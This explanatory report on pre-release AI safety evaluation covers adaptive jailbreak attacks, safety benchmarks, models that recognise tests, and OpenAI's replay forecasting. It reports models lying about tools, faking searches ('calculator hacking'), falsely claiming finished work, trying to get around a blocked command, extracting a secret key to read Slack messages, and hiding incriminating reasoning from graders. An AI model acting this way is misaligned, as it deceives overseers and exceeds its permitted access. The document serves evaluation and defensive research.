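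Muse Spark resisted the elaborate single messages better than Claude Opus 4.6, but after the adaptive attacker had finished, attacks had succeeded on 44.6% of the requests to Muse Spark and 31.7% of those to Claude. A suite with only single messages would have ranked the models wrongly for a persistent attacker.

Some of the rise from stage to stage comes from the number of tries. A request that reached the last stage had already failed about 70 times, and Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much repetition alone can achieve. But both models faced the same stages, so this doesn't explain why their ranking reversed. A more plausible objection is that Meta built the AI attacker partly on a version of Muse Spark, which may have made the attacker better at finding Muse Spark's weaknesses. The competitors' models may also have had filters that Meta could not switch off.

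The same experiment contains a possible case of patching. The Meta AI app did worse than the bare model, and Meta traced this mainly to the app's system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation). Changing that prompt cut the final success rate from 63% to 52%. Meta measured the problem and the repair on the same 202 requests, so the improvement might be smaller on requests it had kept back.

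A patient attacker can often get through eventually, so the cost of an attack can be more informative than a pass rate. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A support company could similarly record how many hours its testers needed for each successful attack.

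### AILuminate

The best-known public benchmark with both open and hidden attacks is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It covers 12 hazard categories. Each language has 12,000 public practice prompts, which developers can use to improve their systems, and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. A group of AI models fine-tuned for the purpose judges the replies.

Every grade except "Excellent" compares a system's violating replies with those of a reference system. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many as the reference, and "Poor" means more than 3 times as many. "Excellent" means fewer than 0.1% of replies are violating.

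MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a second benchmark in the family, adds jailbreaks to the test and gives results for 39 unnamed systems. Under attack, 35 of them got a lower grade than in the ordinary test, 29 by one grade and six by two. Three systems had earned "Very Good" in the ordinary test, but none got more than "Good" under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that safety fell for all the models tested. Both can be right, because a system can give more violating replies and keep its grade.

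The grade boundaries on the results page put the reference system at about 15.4% violating replies, so a system can violate the guidelines in up to 23.1% of its replies and still be graded "Good". A release gate also needs absolute limits, because a system can beat a weak reference and still be unsafe.

AILuminate's safety test also uses only single messages, so it can't detect the weakness that Meta's adaptive attacker found. MLCommons acknowledges that its prompts are artificial, and that results can differ considerably from a system's actual behaviour because of the choice of prompts and errors in the automatic grading. The hidden half should catch a developer who has patched the practice prompts one by one, but is less likely to catch one who has tuned a system to the style both halves share.

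### Outside testing before release

In August 2026, Google and several partners piloted a way to test a model without showing its provider the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a small Gemini model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or replies (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

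This gives a sealed suite much better protection than a promise not to keep prompts. The announcements contain no scores, so they show that the method works technically but not whether it changes results. Google also can't learn from replies it never sees, so testers who use the method still need an open set or some other way to tell the developer what to fix.

Scale AI ran a more conventional private test on Muse Spark, using the hidden part of its FORTRESS benchmark. The risk scores, where lower is better, were 20.3 for Muse Spark, 24.0 for the Meta AI app, 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.8 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 29.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This order broadly matches the result of Meta's adaptive attacks, which makes both results more credible.

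Governments also test models before release, but they often publish little about it. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration had finalized voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. The White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a test's content but publishing its design, and the public can see neither for these tests. The tests also measure what a model can do, while a red-team suite usually measures what an attacker can get it to do despite its safeguards.

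### Why Muse Spark noticed public tests more often

Models also seem less likely to recognise private tests, which may be another advantage. Meta used an AI classifier to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. According to the report's summary, such signs appeared in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of those from Meta's internal ones.

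The detailed section of the same report gives 17.6% and 1.0%. These figures appear to be averages that weight every benchmark equally. Weighting every sample equally, using the numbers in Meta's table, gives about 9.9% and 1.2%. The gap is large by any of these methods, but its size is uncertain. The figures also describe Muse Spark 1.0, which Meta has since followed with Muse Spark 1.1 (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*).

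Meta's two explanations are that the model may have read about the public benchmarks during training and that the internal scenarios may have looked more realistic. The subject of each test probably also matters. The highest rates, nearly 36%, came from the two versions of DeceptionBench, in which a user may tell the model to lie. Without them, the average for public benchmarks falls to 8.6%. Meta's internal tests covered flattery and unclear requests, which look much more like ordinary conversation.

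Meta could separate these explanations by writing new cases in the style of DeceptionBench and keeping them private. If the model flagged the new cases as likely tests just as often as the originals, the style would be the cue. If the rate fell sharply, the model's training data probably included material about the originals.

Some evidence already suggests that keeping tests private is not enough. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran its internal evaluations on Muse Spark and saw more evaluation awareness than in any model it had tested before. The model sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning. It may have learned what Apollo's tests are like from public writing, without having seen these particular ones.

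The suspicion seems to have had a modest effect on scores. On AbstentionBench, which checks whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer, Muse Spark responded correctly in 82% of the samples where it suspected a test and 57% of the others. But it suspected a test in only 100 of 1,178 samples, so even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it raised the total score by only about two points. Suspicion may not have caused the whole difference, since an obvious trick question is easier both to recognise as a test and to answer correctly. Meta found statistically significant differences on two other public benchmarks. It acknowledges that its method would miss cases where a model acts on a suspicion without writing it down.

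The support company should therefore keep its attacks secret and also make them look like real messages, with the same kinds of spelling mistakes, order numbers and attachments that customers send. The testers can check this by mixing each attack with four real messages and asking a support agent and an AI model to pick out the attack. If either succeeds much more often than one time in five, the attacks still look artificial.

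## Replaying real use before release

The support company has records of real customer messages, so it doesn't have to write imitations. In a production replay, a candidate version writes new replies to the recorded messages, and a grader checks them before any customer uses the candidate. The messages come in the same mix that customers send, so a replay can also be used to estimate how often the new version will fail in real use.

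### How a replay works

Suppose an operator at the company prepares a replay of 20,000 messages:

1. The operator draws 20,000 customer messages at random from the past four weeks, along with everything that came before each one in its conversation.
2. A program replaces names, addresses and order numbers with invented ones. These have to look real, or the assistant may learn to spot them, like the order numbers starting with 000.
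3. The program cuts each conversation just after the chosen message, which removes the old version's reply and everything later.
4. The candidate writes the next reply, using a test copy of the company's records.
5. Reviewers search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet. They write grading instructions for every kind, old and new, and then freeze them.
6. The grader counts the failures, and the company records the counts as a forecast.
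7. After the release, the same grader checks a random sample of the new version's real replies, and the company compares the result with the forecast.

In one conversation, a customer asks about a missing parcel. The old version asks for the order number, and the customer gives it and adds that she flies on Thursday. The replay stops there, and the candidate writes the next reply.

Suppose 60 of the 20,000 new replies promise a refund that company policy doesn't allow. If the grader finds 80 such promises in 20,000 real replies after the release, the actual rate is 1.33 times the forecast. Chance could explain this gap, which is about 1.7 standard errors.

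Replay takes little work per message because nobody has to write a standard for each one. Writing 20,000 gate cases at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours. But the grader in a replay has only general instructions, such as "flag any promise of a refund outside the policy", so it may pass a polite reply that gives the wrong delivery date. A gate case with its own standard would catch that error.

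The idea is older than chatbots. In 2011, Lihong Li and colleagues described a replay method for programs that choose which news article to show a reader. Yahoo had shown some readers articles picked at random and recorded who clicked. To test a new program, the researchers ran it through this log. When it chose the article the reader had seen, they used the recorded result, click or no click. Otherwise they skipped the entry. With 20 articles to choose from, only about one entry in 20 counts, but the result is unbiased because the original choice was random.

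A new support assistant will almost never write the same reply as its predecessor, so the log doesn't show how the customer would have reacted to the new reply. A grader has to judge it instead, and many of the problems that can arise with replay come from using the grader's judgment in place of the customer's reaction.

### Shadow running and A/B tests

Two other methods use real traffic. In shadow running, the candidate receives a copy of each message as it arrives and writes a reply that customers never see. In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a random group of customers and the old version to the rest, then compares the two groups.

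| | Replay | Shadow running | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the messages | Days or weeks | None, they are live | None, they are live |
| Who reads the candidate's replies | Graders | Graders | Customers |
| Shows how customers react | No | No | Yes |
| Main danger | The records have changed since | The candidate acts on real accounts | Customers get bad replies |

Shadow running avoids stale records, because the candidate looks up the order at the same moment as the live version. The company must make sure the candidate doesn't issue the same refund a second time. Only an A/B test shows whole conversations between customers and the candidate. It should come last and start with few customers, since any harm it reveals has already happened to a customer.

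An A/B test can also mislead if it measures whether people like the replies. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in its A/B test, but OpenAI had trained it partly on users' ratings. Because the training and the test both rewarded replies that people liked, the test was unlikely to show that the training had gone too far.

The support company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its new version promises refunds too freely, and 74% of 2,000 customers rate it well, compared with 70% of 2,000 for the old version. The gap is 2.8 standard errors, so customers almost certainly prefer the new version. A larger test would make the company more confident in the wrong decision. The company should check the promises against its policy and records, and count complaints and reversed refunds a few weeks later.

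A replay of the GPT-4o update would also have missed the flattery if its grader had predicted users' ratings. It would have needed either a grader that looked for flattery or reviewers who read the replies without a fixed list of faults.

### OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports how well it predicted the behaviour of new ChatGPT models. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each new model wrote replies to its predecessor's conversations, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely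 claiming to have finished work.

For GPT-5.4, the OpenAI researchers registered their forecasts publicly so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed a final set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

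Replay did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, or 27 changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts seven (54%).

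The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 changes, and replay was right each time. In three of those five, the difficult prompts gave no prediction because no model had failed any of the prompts about extremism. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither was much better than chance.

Replay can also predict the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

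| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and a company that saw it before release would have had time to act. The last two forecasts predicted a fall, but the rate rose. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times as common as forecast.

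Errors like these help to explain the study's weakest result. One of the registered hypotheses was that replay would do better than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count:

score = −(K·log p + (N − K)·log(1 − p)) / N

Here p is the forecast rate, K is the number of replies the grader flagged and N is the number it checked. Lower scores are better. Replay had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse than the simple assumption's (p = 0.66). Replay would have had the better average without fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but it isn't valid to drop two bad forecasts after seeing the results, and a release gate exists largely to catch increases like the ones in those two behaviours.

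Replay was closer than the simple assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This pattern is of limited help to a company deciding on a release, because the company doesn't yet know which rates will change.

Replay also estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did for six of nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). This result reflects a correction the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, when they found a mistake that made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. They say nobody should treat the corrected result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

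Replay can find new kinds of failure as well as count known ones. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the replayed conversations would have discovered calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. This is limited evidence that the search would catch the next new kind, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour found in retrospect.

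### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users change what they ask, or because the replay differs from the live system. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on its own users' conversations. Suppose the support company does the same with promises of refunds outside the policy:

- The replay on the old version's conversations, made before the release, gives 20 per 100,000 replies.
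- A replay on the new version's own conversations gives 24.
- The real rate after the release is 60.

The change in customers' messages accounts for a factor of 24/20, or 1.2. The difference between the replay and the live system accounts for 60/24, or 2.5. Multiplying them gives the total error, a factor of 3. The two errors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the replay is realistic.

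In OpenAI's study, the largest errors came mainly from the replay's environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main fault was software that generated replies differently in the replay than in the live system, and they have since fixed it. They also think that using only the latest conversations would have helped, because rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changed the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

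Before a release, a company can measure the replay environment's error by replaying the current model on that model's recent conversations and comparing the result with how it behaved in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misrepresenting work.

To make the forecast, OpenAI compared a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, with a replay of GPT-5.5 on the same kind of traffic, so that any oddity affecting both replays equally would cancel out. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30%. It judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk and released the model. The threshold for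 a significant change was lenient, since up to one comparison in ten would pass it by chance.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software. Forecasting is much less useful to a gate when this happens, because a team has less reason to be careful if nobody can check its prediction. The support company should keep the old software and grader running until it has compared each forecast with the real rate.

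### Replaying an assistant that uses tools

A faithful replay is much harder when the candidate uses tools. Suppose the customer with the missing parcel wrote three weeks ago, and the parcel arrived the next day. If the candidate looks up the order in today's records, it will tell her that the parcel has arrived, and the grader will count a sensible reply as a mistake. The company needs a copy of its records as they stood when she wrote.

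For agents that write software, replaying real use would mean reconstructing files, websites and other programs' responses as they were at a particular moment. Letting an unreleased agent use the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5.

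The simulator worked badly without help. The researchers gave it the original conversation, so that it could reuse real responses when the new agent took the same steps. They also gave it a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

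GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed faults that another judge would detect. In OpenAI's later replays, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won about 42% of comparisons.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A grader looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The gap is nearly four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

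### Whether the model notices

A replay should be hard to recognise as a test, since everything before the new reply comes from a real conversation. Williams and colleagues checked this by collecting GPT-5.2's replies from real use, a replay and traditional tests, which included coding tasks, a mathematics exam and scenarios designed to tempt the model to deceive. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then looked for signs of evaluation awareness.

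| Sign | Real traffic | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model judges the conversation to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The false alarms in real traffic often involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. In the traditional tests, the clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py.

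The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of replay, because none of these traditional tests consisted of ordinary chat messages. OpenAI says many of its traditional tests use real traffic and don't have this problem. A gate set of realistic customer messages would probably fall between replay and these traditional tests. Meta's internal tests did too, as Muse Spark flagged them as likely tests less often than public ones.

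Models may more easily notice that they are being tested when a replay uses simulated tools. In the 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several different models produced the original traffic, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in the replay and in real use. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result.

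### Replay with public conversations

Outside auditors can't see a company's conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. Forecasts from the replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time.

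Auditors also cannot see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the work to five OpenAI models. The approach failed on six behaviours that matter most when models act as agents, such as lying about tools, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

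Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating alignment tests, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They also suggest that Petri's overall scores may partly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts, rather than the serious dangers it was designed to find.

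WildChat is useful for auditing but would make a poor release gate, because any developer can download the conversations and train on them, as with any other public test.

### How a team could still game a replay

Replay removes some of the easiest ways to game a gate. The support team can't study next week's messages in advance, and training its assistant on the kinds of request customers send helps those customers. Drawing a new sample for each release also gives the team little chance to tune its assistant to the quirks of one set of cases.

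The most obvious remaining problem is that the replayed conversations may also be training data. OpenAI trains its models partly on information from users, and it replays conversations from users who allow it to use their data for model improvement. It doesn't say whether it used the same conversations for both, but a company with a single pool of consented data could easily do so. If the support company trained its assistant on corrected versions of April's conversations, replaying April would measure how well the assistant had memorized the corrections.

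The remedy is to replay only conversations from after the last date in the training data. If the data ends on 30 April, the replay starts with messages from 1 May. Recent traffic also seems to produce better forecasts. Some May messages will continue complaints that began in April, so the company should also report the results separately for customers who don't appear in the training data.

The replay can also mislead if the team trains the assistant with the replay's grader. The assistant may learn to promise an unauthorised refund in words the grader misses, such as "I'll make sure you get your money back". The check after release won't reveal this, because it uses the same grader. The forecast will then match the rate measured after release, but both will be too low. The replay therefore needs a grader that the team can't use for training, and people should recheck a random sample of the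 replies it passes.

Even an accurate grader can understate changes in rare behaviour. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 reveal private information, and the grader finds all of them but also wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. If the new version halves the number of real leaks, the count of flagged replies falls from 30 to 25, so a 50% improvement looks like 17%. When so few replies are flagged, a person should read them all.

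Graders that read a model's reasoning can also miss misbehavior when the model writes nothing revealing. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 may reflect failures that the grader could no longer detect. Tests of the models' actions suggest that much of the improvement is real. For example, after a safety check blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. The support company's grader should likewise check what happened in the test records as well as what the assistant wrote.

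The old version's replies also affect the result. If it offered a customer a voucher that it shouldn't have, the candidate has to continue from there, although it might never have made the offer. The candidate also gets no credit for a better opening question, because the old version has already asked one. Williams and colleagues replay only one reply per conversation and saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several in early experiments. The company can check for this problem by separately scoring the candidate's replies to customers' opening messages, since no earlier reply influences those.

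Somebody also chooses which conversations to leave out. OpenAI excluded its employees' chats from the ChatGPT study, along with business accounts and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. Excluding employees is sensible because developers could otherwise fill the logs with easy messages. But if the support company excluded conversations with attachments, it would miss every attack with instructions hidden in an attached document. It should write down its exclusions before the replay and list them beside the result.

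### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A smaller company that replays only 20,000 messages has a 63% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 20,000 messages, and only a 10% chance of seeing one that happens once in 200,000.

As with stolen accounts in the gate set, the company can include extra risky messages and give each one less weight. Suppose 2% of messages concern access to an account. The company replays 2,000 of those and 2,000 others, and the assistant fails on 10 of the first group and two of the second. The estimated failure rate across all messages is

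0.02 × (10 / 2,000) + 0.98 × (2 / 2,000) ≈ 0.11%

A plain sample of 4,000 would have contained only about 80 messages about account access, and probably no failures among them. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of targeted sampling for future versions of their method. Such sampling still can't find a danger that no recorded message triggers, so the company also needs adversarial tests.

### Consent and privacy

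Many customers who write to a support assistant don't expect the company to reuse their messages for testing. For its ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it left out Temporary Chats. Software removed account details and other identifying information before the tests, and OpenAI published only overall rates.

Removing names doesn't always make a message anonymous. "I run the bakery opposite the station, and my wedding cake boxes went to my ex-husband" contains no name, but many people in a small town would know who wrote it. Customers also mention other people, who never agreed to this use. The company should therefore treat replayed messages as private even after cleaning them, limit who can open them, and set a date for deleting them. If it sends them to an outside model or grader, its agreement with the customer must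 also allow that.

When a customer withdraws consent or asks the company to delete a conversation, the company should remove that conversation from the replay as well, so it can't always rerun an old replay exactly. It can keep the counts, the grader's instructions and the version's hash, which contain no customer's words.

Consent also affects the forecast, because the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose 40% of customers agree, and the assistant fails on 1% of their messages but on 3% of everyone else's. The replay will predict a failure rate of 1%, while the real rate is 2.2%. If the company checks its forecast using only consenting customers' messages, it will find 1% and conclude that the forecast was right. It can notice the problem from complaint and refund totals, which cover all customers without anyone reading their conversations.
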